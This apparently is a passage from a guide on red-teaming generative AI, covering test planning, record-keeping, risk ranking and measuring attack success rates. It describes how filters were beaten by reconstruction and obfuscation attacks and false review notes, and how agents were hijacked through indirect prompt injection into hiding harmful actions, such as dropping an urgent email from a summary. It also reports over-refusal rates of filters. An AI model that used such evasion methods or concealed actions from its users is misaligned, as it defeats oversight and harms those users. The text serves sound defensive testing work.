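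People who have a list tend to look for what is on it. If the managers had handed out their list on the first day, the testers would probably have spent the week on doses and prescriptions. In open-ended probing, however, everyone may pursue whatever seems most interesting and leave dull but important areas untested. Guided rounds fill these gaps and let the team test the mitigations for harms it already knows about. The team can add to the list throughout, and a new harm can displace an old priority. Microsoft recommends open-ended probing before guided rounds because teams need to uncover blind spots, but it doesn't compare teams that worked in different orders.

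Between rounds, a team can switch assignments so that a tester who attacked the dosing advice moves to privacy. A newcomer may try things that the previous tester had stopped thinking of. Repetition is a problem, and *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which attacks written by crowds of paid workers tended to follow templates and added little coverage. But switching takes time, because testers must learn new instructions, and it conflicts with Microsoft's other advice to give specialists the harms they know best. The pharmacy could avoid that conflict by rotating the attackers while its pharmacist still judges every answer about medicines. Once the product has a working interface, the team can also assign people to features, such as order tracking or the leaflet search, so that no part goes untested.

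### Bing Chat

Microsoft developed this approach while working on Bing Chat, the search chatbot it launched in February 2023. According to Microsoft's account in the Frontier Model Forum collection, the company learned of OpenAI's new model GPT-4 in October 2022 and assembled more than 20 specialists from fields such as law, policy, engineering and security. These specialists probed the raw model, without Microsoft's mitigations, to find as many risks and failures as they could. The group also gave a few national security specialists access to the model and interviewed them about the risks in their field.

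During Bing Chat's development, more than 50 specialists began a second round of testing with the mitigations in place. In weekly sprints, they tested the highest-priority features and risks, wrote up the results and passed them to the teams responsible for measurement and mitigation. They found a series of risks that were missing from the first round's list, and Microsoft changed its priorities to investigate them.

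Microsoft concludes that a company has to test both the base model and the application, because many risks depend on how people will use the product. The case only partly supports this. The second round had more than twice as many people and a weekly schedule, so testers may have found some of the new risks because of the extra effort, not because they were testing the application. Microsoft doesn't name or count the new risks. The first list was clearly incomplete, but Microsoft's account doesn't cover what users found after the launch, so readers can't tell how complete the second list was.

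### Starting from the risks

The Japan AI Safety Institute asks for two kinds of scenario before testing begins. One is a risk scenario, which describes where something could go wrong and what damage would follow. To write one, the team studies how the system is structured, how people use it and which information needs protecting. The team also has to consider toxic output, misinformation, unfairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security and robustness.

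The person who leads the attacks describes scenarios an attacker might try. Technical staff judge whether each one would work and how far the damage would spread, and managers estimate what it would cost the business. The team keeps the scenarios that are likely to succeed or would do great damage.

An attack scenario then plans how to bring the damage about, in three stages. In one of the institute's examples, a chatbot that can search an organisation's database reveals one member's confidential information to another. Adapted to the pharmacy, the plan would be:

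1. Check whether the order records contain more personal information than the chatbot needs.
2. Pose as another customer and try to get the model to produce that customer's prescriptions.
3. If it does, see whether the answer gets past the output filter and reaches the screen.

The pharmacy can see which layer failed by splitting an attack up like this. If the filter catches the answer at the third stage, customers are safe for now, but the model would still hand over the prescriptions without the filter.

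The attacks begin only after these steps, when automated tools try a large stock of known prompts on the model alone. Many of the successes they report are false, so specialists check the promising ones by hand, adapt them to the system and use them against the whole application. If the team drops a high-risk scenario for legal or ethical reasons, it still describes the scenario in its report, so that managers don't assume the danger is absent because no one tested for it.

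In *AI security testing* by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, the team also identifies likely threats and designs attack scenarios before it runs any tests. This order suits complicated systems, because anyone with a diagram of the system can see that the model reads leaflets from the database, whereas a tester at a chat window may never think of planting a false one. But a planning meeting can only produce risks that somebody there imagines, and the pharmacy's managers hadn't imagined the customer with a stroke. The Japanese institute allows for this by telling testers to change or add scenarios when they discover something new. A small team would probably do well to spend a few days on open-ended probing first and bring the results to the planning meeting.

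The institute also requires the person planning the attacks to be independent of the managers responsible for the system, while Microsoft only recommends including some ordinary users who had no part in developing it.

### Keeping records

A finding is of little use if nobody can reproduce it. Microsoft's minimum record is the date, the input, the output and, where available, an identifier for the exchange. Testers can add notes. The record should also include the endpoint, since Microsoft wants it in the report and testers are unlikely to remember it a month later. For the pharmacy, one row of the record might contain the following.

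| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Finding 2-017, with the chatbot's own conversation number |
| Date | 14 May, 10:42 |
| Endpoint | Test copy of the chatbot, version 3.1, all filters on |
| Input | Full text of three messages in which a parent asks about giving adult tablets to a four-year-old |
| Output | Full text and a screenshot; the chatbot simply halves the adult dose |
| Notes | No disguise used. Happened in 3 of 10 attempts. Pharmacist judges the dose unsafe |

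An engineer can use the conversation number to look up what the filters did with each message. The date and version show whether the finding came before or after a change to the system. The record needs all three messages because the first two may have caused the mistake in the third.

Microsoft suggests a shared spreadsheet for recording results, so that testers can get ideas from one another and avoid duplicates. Sharing could also draw everyone towards the first weakness anyone finds, so a team might keep entries private during the open-ended round and share them afterwards. Microsoft also warns against asking testers to record so much information that it overwhelms them.

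The Japanese institute relies less on testers' notes. It recommends taking screenshots of successful attacks and using a proxy, a program that sits between the tester and the system and copies everything the tester sends. The proxy also records failed attempts, which a busy tester is likely to leave out.

Failed attempts need care because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore recommends making the same attack several times. If an attack works with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it work at least once in $n$ attempts is

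$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

A tester learns very little from a single blocked attempt, because an attack that works one time in ten has a 90% chance of failing on the first try. Ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 attempts raise it to 90%.

When the attacks are over, the team asks the system's managers to delete the testers' accounts and restore any protections relaxed for the test. The team keeps the records secure because they contain working attacks.

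### Ranking and reporting the findings

A round usually produces more findings than a product team can fix at once. Microsoft ranks harms by factors including their severity and the contexts in which they are likely to come up. The Japanese institute weighs the likelihood of a successful attack against the damage it would do. Many organisations score severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores.

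| Finding | Severity | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe dose for a child | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Another customer's prescriptions, after a long attack | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| System prompt revealed | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Rude poem about a rival pharmacy | 1 | 3 | 3 |

For the prescriptions, likelihood depends on whether somebody will attack and whether the attack will work. For the child's dose there is no attacker, so likelihood depends on how often parents ask and how often the chatbot gets the answer wrong. Both scores are judgements, because examples from red teaming don't measure frequency.

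Multiplying severity by likelihood can also mislead, because a rare but fatal mistake (5 × 1) scores the same as a trivial one that happens constantly (1 × 5). It therefore makes sense to review all findings with the highest severity separately. The revealed system prompt scores low because it hurts nobody directly, but the Japanese institute points out that attackers can use such leaks to prepare further attacks. If the system prompt describes how the chatbot looks up orders, the leak makes the attack on the prescriptions easier, and the team should raise that attack's likelihood score.

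Microsoft recommends short, regular reports that list the main problems, link to the raw data, outline the next rounds and acknowledge the testers. If the examples are disturbing, the report should open with a warning.

The Japanese institute divides reporting between two groups. The red team first writes up the facts, including the dates and conditions of testing, the routes it took and the scenarios it covered. For each successful attack, it gives the prompts and responses, explains why it counted the attack as a success and notes whether the system's operators noticed. That last item tests the logging layer, which a tester can't assess from the chatbot's answers alone. The red team also suggests fixes, and the system's managers check the report for factual errors. The managers then write a second report on the consequences for the business, which goes to senior management if necessary.

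This keeps the testers' facts apart from commercial judgements, but it leaves the managers responsible for the product, who may be under pressure to launch on time, to decide how serious its faults are. Giving senior management both reports would be a simple safeguard.

The managers then plan the fixes in stages. To correct the mistake about the child's dose, the pharmacy might stop the chatbot that same day from answering any question about children's medicines, add a filter for such questions within a week, and later rewrite the instructions and leaflets behind the mistake. In the Japanese procedure, the red team disbands once management has approved the plan, so other people may have to repeat the attacks after the fix, with only the records to guide them. The institute also advises occasional new tests after release, for instance when somebody changes the system prompt or the security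 measures. Microsoft's procedure has no such end point, since each report includes notice of the next round.

### New guidance and standards in 2026

The Japan AI Safety Institute first published its guide in September 2024. For the March 2025 revision, it tested the procedure on a system that answers questions from stored documents, as the pharmacy's chatbot does with its leaflets. The institute has promised further revisions, but the 2025 version was still the latest in August 2026.

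OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, published in October 2026, has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the possible points of attack, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. In computer security, persistence means keeping access after the first break-in. Microsoft's guide has no equivalent phase. Persistence matters most for AI agents and other systems that store information between conversations, where one planted instruction could keep working for weeks.

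An international standard for red teaming AI is still being developed. ISO and IEC registered the project in April 2025 as part 7 of their series on testing AI, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. It will cover planning, carrying out, documenting and reporting a red-teaming exercise for any type of AI system. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, still listed it as work in progress in August 2026. A working group has also prepared a draft of part 8, which will cover systems that turn text prompts into text and will include red teaming among its methods. Until these parts are published, companies that report having red-teamed a product have no common international procedure to cite, so readers need to know which targets they tested, with which layers switched on and for how long.

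## What testers find in filters, models and applications

Engineers need to know which layer should have stopped a failure before they can fix it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes an output filter that works alongside an earlier input filter to protect an AI agent, a model that can act through tools such as email or a web browser. Its developers assign each successful attack to the input filter if the prompt was recognisably harmful, or to the output filter if the prompt looked acceptable but the answer turned harmful. They then train the filter that missed the attack on it. Testers also find failures that no filter could have prevented, in the model's training, the software that connects the parts and the application.

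### Filters

Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that beat Anthropic's first system, which filtered prompts and answers separately. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker breaks a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, scatters them through a longer text and has the model put them back together. The input filter misses the request because it isn't readable until the model assembles it. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, and the key to the disguise is in the prompt, which the output filter never receives.

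Anthropic had expected some of the ways attackers would disguise their requests. According to its paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, it trained the first input filter to block prompts that try to set up a code, or that ask for answers nobody could understand without the prompt. Attackers still found disguises that the filter didn't recognise.

An "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and answer together as the model writes, replaced the old output filter. It also helps against reconstruction attacks, because the model often reassembles the pieces in a form that resembles the ciphers the filter has learned to block. The new filter had fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per query, but some of that gain may come from its being a larger model than the old one. The new system cost about 50% more to run.

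A filter built from a language model is itself open to prompt injection. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), government testers got harmful text past early filters by adding false notes, such as a claim that a person had already reviewed the text. The testers worked for America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic patched this weakness, but it restructured its safeguards in response to a universal jailbreak that encoded the whole exchange, because a patch would have stopped only that attack without fixing the underlying weakness.

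Filters also work less well when attackers spread their instructions over several messages, according to the survey *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). They can miss answers that open with a refusal or disclaimer and then supply harmful content anyway. The developers of HaloGuard track these answers separately to check whether the opening makes the filter more likely to miss the harmful content.

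### Faults in the software around a filter

During Anthropic's 2025 trial, one participant submitted what looked like a universal jailbreak. The output filter had flagged the harmful answers, but an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred English words, after the flag.

A test of the filter alone would have scored those answers as caught. Such tests are common because replaying stored attacks against a classifier takes much less work than attacking a whole product. Cunningham and colleagues replayed about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming. They counted an attack as stopped if the filter flagged it at any point, and acknowledged that this might underestimate the attack success rate.

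Testers have to use the deployed product and look at what reaches the screen to find a fault like the 128-token error. The pharmacy's testers could set the filter to block a harmless phrase, then send that phrase through the website, the phone app and an uploaded file, with streaming on and off. If the phrase gets through on any route, that route has a fault, however good the classifier is.

AISI found faults of this kind in OpenAI's products in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes configuration errors that let malicious content into or out of the products without triggering moderation. The institute's testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, and others led it to change the product's engineering or how it enforced its policies. OpenAI had given the testers internal documents and switched off account bans for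 them, so an ordinary attacker would have had more trouble finding the same faults.

In 2026 AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, and OpenAI updated them. According to The Decoder, AISI could not verify how well the final safeguards worked because of a configuration problem in the deployed version.

### Models

A model's refusals can depend on the format of the request. Microsoft's red team tested a model that accepts images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when testers put the instructions in an image. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to insufficient safety training. The model could read words in images, but its training to refuse had probably used mostly typed text.

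A model's abilities also determine which attacks are worth trying. A small model that can't decode a message can't follow the instructions in it, so testing it with encoded prompts is a waste of time. In Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the larger models were generally better at following instructions, which makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to jailbreak.

Anyone who uses a model through its API can supply a false conversation history as well as a prompt. Timm and colleagues list parts of the input that an attack can manipulate, including invented earlier turns in which the model appears to have already helped with something similar. The model cannot check this history because it has no separate memory of the conversation.

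Weaknesses also vary by subject. When FAR.AI compared two versions of xAI's model Grok, the number of expert-built jailbreaks that were universal in biology fell from ten to none. In each of the other four fields, including chemistry and explosives, the newer version had about as many as before, or more. An outside tester can't tell whether the improvement in biology came from a change to the model or to a filter.

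A system prompt can make up for some of a model's weaknesses. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) reports that the model responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The safety instructions in the system prompt on Anthropic's own website improved its behaviour. A business that uses a model through an API can't assume that such instructions are included, and may have to write and test its own.

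### Applications

An application gives a model private data that it can leak and tools that it can misuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted text may produce any output, including any private information in its input. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover an application's internal functions. They then planted instructions in material that the application would read, which made it write a script calling those functions. Running the script extracted users' private data. Learning the function names, which might look like a minor leak on its own, made this theft possible.

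Text filters are poorly suited to catching misuse of tools. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) tested attacks hidden in the descriptions that tell a model how a tool works. The attacker presents the harmful action as a normal step in using the tool, so the text the filter checks looks like an ordinary technical instruction. Adding a filter reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o by only 15.3%. The rate went up on a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because the filter's instructions interfered with the model's tendency to refuse. Both models are now old, but a newer model wouldn't help the filter tell a harmful instruction from a routine one.

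Some security flaws have nothing to do with the language model, and testers would miss them if they only typed prompts. Microsoft's testers examined an application that processed video with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling media files. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file that caused the server to send requests to internal systems closed to outsiders, a flaw known as server-side request forgery. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

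Conventional software flaws can be more dangerous when combined with prompt injection. In 2025 CAISI found two such flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with a prompt injection and, in about half of their attempts, bypassed other protections that had seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the agent's computer for that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A team of security engineers with no one who knew how to hijack an agent might well have dismissed both flaws as harmless.

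### Agent competitions

Two public competitions measured how often people can make agents misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that in the first, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and produced over 62,000 policy violations. Participants attacked either directly, through the user's own messages, or indirectly, through instructions hidden in outside material.

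| What the agent did | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |

These are success rates per user session. The overall rate per attempt was only about 3.4%, so comparing the columns is more informative than looking at any one figure. Indirect attacks may work better because, as Timm and colleagues observe, models sometimes treat tool output as more authoritative than user input.

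The second competition covered only indirect attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final message to the user. In one scenario, an assistant checking for urgent email marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of the summary.

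In all, 8,648 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate how often models were hijacked, because an attempt counted as a success only if it also hid the harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the concealment requirement.

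Dziemian and colleagues regard their attack success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since participants could read the conversation and knew which action to trigger. Real attackers would usually have to guess both. But the rates average over beginners, experts and unfinished drafts, so a skilled attacker with the same information could succeed more often.

The competition also showed that attacks carry over mainly from more resistant models to less resistant ones. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. One template needed only small changes to work in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the models share a weakness in how they learn to follow instructions. Within the Claude family, more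 capable models resisted attacks better, but across all the models the correlation between capability and resistance was weak and could have been due to chance.

A newer model shows the same gap between direct and indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones in OpenAI's tests. At the higher rate, an agent that reads thousands of emails and web pages a day could still fail often if many of them contained attacks.

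### Failures that ordinary users meet

Microsoft's red team also poses as users with no malicious intent. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a harmful answer is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when an attacker has worked to get it. In one set of tests, team members held long conversations with chatbots while playing people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who intended to harm themselves.

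Content filters may not help much here. A reply that dismisses a grieving person or agrees that things are hopeless may contain nothing forbidden, and may be harmful only because of what the person wrote ten messages earlier. Microsoft is therefore developing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. For each kind of situation, the guidelines give examples of acceptable and risky responses and rank the possible harm to the user by severity. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method but don't report how often the chatbots failed.

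Some failures show up only when testers repeat a request. To look for gender bias in an image generator, one red team wrote prompts that didn't specify anyone's gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. A male boss in one picture is not unusual, but male bosses in 48 out of 50 would be a clear pattern.

Users of languages other than English can also get weaker protection without trying to evade it, though the evidence is mixed. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, yet their refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Models have plenty of text to learn from in all three, so the result may not hold for a language with less, such as Khmer. Filters can also work less well in some languages than in others. On a combined measure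 of missed harm and false alarms, where 100 is perfect, *HaloGuard 2.0* scored 88.4 in Spanish and 83.5 in Chinese. Its average over all the languages tested was 83.1, so it must have scored below that in some of the others.

### Over-refusal

A blocked harmless request is also a finding, and testers can trace it to a layer as they would a harmful answer. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter called Jev on harmless prompts from XSTest, a public collection of questions that can sound dangerous. The filter blocked 24 of them and the model behind it refused another three, so retraining the model to refuse less would have recovered at most three answers.

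Keyword detectors can miscount refusals. When the researchers ran the model without the filter, their detector recorded three refusals of harmless prompts, but one was a friendly answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

The prototype in Anthropic's 2025 trial refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product. Anthropic's later filter for chemical weapons refused an additional 0.38% of traffic overall, but the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so the rate among chemistry students could be much higher than the average. A version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

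Testers can look for over-refusal by writing harmless requests that come close to a forbidden subject. For a pharmacy's chatbot, they might write a nurse's question about the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, or a parent's question about what to do after a child has swallowed some tablets. If a filter blocks the parent's question because it mentions an overdose, the chatbot withholds urgent advice, and testers should rate that failure as severe as a dangerous answer.

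## Turning findings into measurements

Suppose a clinic has a chatbot that answers patients' questions about appointments and medicines. A red team reports ten conversations in which the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose. These examples don't show how often that happens, since they may have come from fifty conversations or fifty thousand. Even knowing the total wouldn't help much, because testers reuse ways of disguising a request that work and drop the ones that fail.

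The examples red teamers find are still the right place to start. Microsoft recommends a round of manual red teaming before any systematic measurement, because a team first has to find out which harms to measure.

### Measuring the clinic's chatbot

The clinic and its figures are invented, but the steps would suit most chatbots.

The team first defines the harm as any answer that gives a dose above the maximum for the patient's age in the clinic's medicines list, or that tells a patient to change a prescribed dose without asking a clinician. An answer with the right tablet but the wrong interval also counts if the day's total exceeds the maximum.

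Next the team needs a representative set of requests, and the right set depends on what the clinic wants to measure. The clinic chooses to measure how well the chatbot resists attack, so the team writes attack prompts. If the clinic wanted to know how often patients get a dangerous answer, the team would instead draw questions at random from the chatbot's logs. The team lists the medicines patients ask about most and the five kinds of disguise the testers tried, then writes 40 prompts for each disguise, 200 in all. It includes the disguises that mostly failed, because leaving them out would raise the attacks' measured success rate.

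Every prompt must also ask for something that the chatbot ought to refuse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that other researchers had used to rank jailbreaks. Of the ten prompts about political activity, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's usage policy, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. The prompts about adult content included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and an answer to it would still count as a successful attack.

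The clinic's team then sets the rule for success before anyone sees a result, because a team that chose its rule afterwards could pick whichever one made the chatbot look best. Each prompt gets one try in a new conversation with all filters on, and the try succeeds if anything on the patient's screen meets the definition of the harm. The team also decides in advance to resend a prompt if the service returns an error.

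Two nurses grade the answers without knowing which disguise produced them, and a pharmacist settles disagreements. They find that 60 of the 200 attack prompts succeeded, a rate of 30%.

Another 200 prompts written in the same way would probably give a slightly different number, so the team reports an interval. For $x$ successes in $n$ tries, with $\hat p = x/n$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

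where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For the clinic it runs from 24.1% to 36.7%. If the team repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives almost the same result here (23.6% to 36.4%) but breaks down near zero. With no successes in 200 tries, it gives an interval of exactly 0% to 0%, as if the team had proved the chatbot safe. The Wilson interval runs up to 1.9%.

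The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts and in the chatbot's answers. It assumes that the nurses' verdicts are correct and that the prompts are independent, although 200 light rewordings of ten ideas would provide much less information than 200 separate ideas. The 30% is a share of attack prompts, so it doesn't estimate the share for patients' questions.

### One try, ten tries or a hundred

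An attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed under a stated rule. An "attack" can mean a single attempt or a whole request, and these definitions can give different rates when testers try a request more than once.

Suppose the clinic's team instead tries 20 requests ten times each and again gets 60 successes in 200 attempts. Two chatbots could reach that total in very different ways.

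| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 6 requests succeed every time, 14 never do | Every request succeeds 3 times in 10 |
| Rate per attempt | 30% | 30% |
| Requests with at least one success | 30% | 100% |
| Requests that succeed every time | 30% | 0% |

The success rate per attempt describes the risk for a patient who asks once. An attacker who wants one dangerous answer can keep trying, so the share of requests with at least one success matters more. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the strictest count, in which every attempt must succeed, to test whether a jailbreak works reliably. The clinic would also repair the two chatbots differently, because Chatbot A has six specific gaps, while B's refusals are unreliable everywhere.

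The formula for repeated attempts, $1-(1-p)^n$, applies here too, where $p$ is the chance of success on each try and $n$ is the number of tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that if $p$ is 1%, 90 tries raise the chance of at least one success to about 60%, although the attack itself is no better.

Measured success rates can climb more slowly over repeated attempts than a fixed chance per attempt would predict. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. A fixed 4.7% chance on every attempt would have given 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The attacks probably succeeded easily against some targets and hardly ever against others. *Statistical Estimation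 of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for this by treating the chance of success as unknown and variable. Extrapolating from a single-attempt rate with one fixed $p$ tends to overestimate a persistent attacker's success.

An attack's success rate depends on the setting as much as on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's documentation. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a prompt injection worked 17.8% of the time on one attempt without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. A single success rate for this model is therefore hard to interpret without the setting, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on.

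### When a comparison is fair

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft examine when two attack success rates can be compared. They give the example of a drug trial that reports two-year survival for patients on the new drug and three-year survival for those on the old one. A statistical test might rule out luck as the reason for the difference, but the comparison would still be invalid because the two numbers estimate different things. The researchers argue that published comparisons of jailbreaks often have this fault.

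In their account, an attack success rate is an estimate of a probability that nobody observes directly. To define that probability, testers must specify which answers count as a success, what population of harmful requests they have in mind, and the conditions of the attack, such as the number of tries and the model's settings. A comparison of two rates is then meaningful if it has two properties:

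- **Conceptual coherence:** comparing the two underlying probabilities would actually support the conclusion, for example that one model is safer.
- **Measurement validity:** each rate accurately measures the probability it is supposed to measure.

One of their cases fails on coherence because it compares an attack given many tries with an attack given one. Researchers had reported that an attack that varies the model's settings succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for a rival that adds a computed string of characters to the request. The first attack generated 392 answers per request, eight at each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, while the rival generated only one. With 392 tries, an attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once on 98% of requests.

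Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of this experiment on Llama 2, an early open model from Meta, and collected 49 answers to every prompt at each setting. About 20% of individual answers succeeded at nearly every setting. But the share of prompts with at least one success rose as the settings made the model's word choice more random. The extra randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts and raised it slightly above zero for others, which is often enough for at least one success in 49 tries.

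A fair test of a jailbreak should give the plain request as many tries as the jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 plain requests to Llama 2 fifty times each, with the randomness of its output set very high, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on that model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is rough. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 50 plain requests at an ordinary randomness setting. Under their strictest grader, none succeeded with a single try, but half succeeded at least once in 100 tries.

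Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks. At first, repeatedly rewriting a request did better than wrapping it in layers of fiction, by 64% to 32%. When they limited both attacks to five answers per request, the fiction attack did better, by 66% to 16%. The limit doesn't explain the whole reversal, because they also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one.

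Even with equal numbers of tries, a poor grader can make a comparison invalid. The crudest graders count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks, and by that rule the best was translating requests into languages with little training data, which succeeded 96.0% of the time. When a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were, the same attack scored 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. The researchers read 50 answers from one model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. However, the stricter grader does not always give the lower figure. For the attack that used layers of fiction, the language model's grading gave 37.3%, while a third grader, a trained classifier, found no successes.

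Grading mistakes matter more when they affect some models more than others. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which exactly half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and a grader is right 80% of the time on both. If the grader catches 76% of the successes on the first model and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, the measured success rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of the successes on the second model and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, the measured rate is 60%, and the second model looks less safe. In a published case that they cite, the rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based grader, but 64% and 36% with a grader built on ChatGPT.

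They recommend defining exactly what a rate estimates, checking that the requests are really harmful, and reporting the grader's errors separately for each model and each jailbreak. Few jailbreak studies do the last of these. The two properties are sufficient for a meaningful comparison, but a rough conclusion can hold without them if the gap is large enough. FAR.AI's red-teamer built 500 attacks, of which 385 were universal in at least one field against Grok 4.5 and none were against Claude Fable 5. Grading errors are very unlikely to account for that difference, but they could easily account for one between 46% and 60%. The argument also doesn't apply to red teams that only look for examples.

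### Grading against an unguarded model

For questions about weapons, a plain yes or no is too coarse, because a vague answer and a detailed one may both count as compliance. Rubric grading measures how much a jailbreak extracts. The yardstick is an unguarded model, meaning the same or a similar model without safety layers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the procedure:

1. The unguarded model answers the forbidden question several times.
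2. A language model lists the details that these answers have in common. This list is the rubric.
3. Another language model counts how many items on the list appear in a tester's answer.
4. The graders compare this count with the average count for the unguarded model's own answers.

Suppose the forbidden question were how to bake sourdough bread. The rubric might have twelve items, such as the ratio of flour to water and the oven temperature, and the unguarded answers might contain ten of them on average. An answer with five items, obtained by a tester, would then have half the detail of an unguarded one, which was the threshold for payment in Anthropic's bounty programme.

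Results depend heavily on the threshold for success. Nine of the 113 reports in that programme contained answers to more than six of the ten target questions at half the unguarded model's detail, but none contained answers to more than five at a similar level of detail to the unguarded model. In Anthropic's automated tests of a later filter, an answer had to address the question and cover only a quarter of the topics in unguarded answers, including at least two harmful ones. FAR.AI requires an answer to include half of the harmful items on the rubric itself and to score highly with separate graders for compliance and relevance, so the same answer could pass one test and fail the other.

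Anthropic's testers also found ways to raise their scores without getting much dangerous help. Some paraphrased the forbidden question until it was nearly harmless, and the model's ordinary technical answer happened to overlap with the rubric. In the bread example, a tester might ask how bakeries keep yeast healthy and collect points for temperatures and timings. Others got the model to write very long answers, since a long, technical answer will match some rubric items by volume alone. These were the two main strategies in the most serious reports, and Anthropic believes that many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's.

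In a later comparison, Anthropic took a random tenth of the queries from the programme and tried them on models with different protection. The unguarded model gave an answer that passed the rubric only about 16% of the time, probably because testers had changed the meaning of the questions so much. The rate was about 14% with refusal training, 2% when an input filter was added, and 0.5% with both filters. The fair comparison is between 0.5% and 16%, because about 84% of the queries would have failed the rubric with no safety layers at all. The 0.5% figure therefore doesn't mean that the safety layers stopped 99.5% of dangerous attempts.

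FAR.AI's method makes paraphrasing harder. Its rubrics count only harmful items, and its relevance grader checks the answer against the attacker's original goal. Neither directly penalises padding. One remedy would be to grade each answer only up to the typical length of an unguarded one.

### What an attack does to the quality of an answer

A rubric measures whether a detail is present, but many of the details a jailbroken model gives may be wrong. Checking weapons instructions for accuracy requires specialists and can itself be dangerous. Researchers therefore apply jailbreaks to exam questions with known answers and measure how far the model's score falls.

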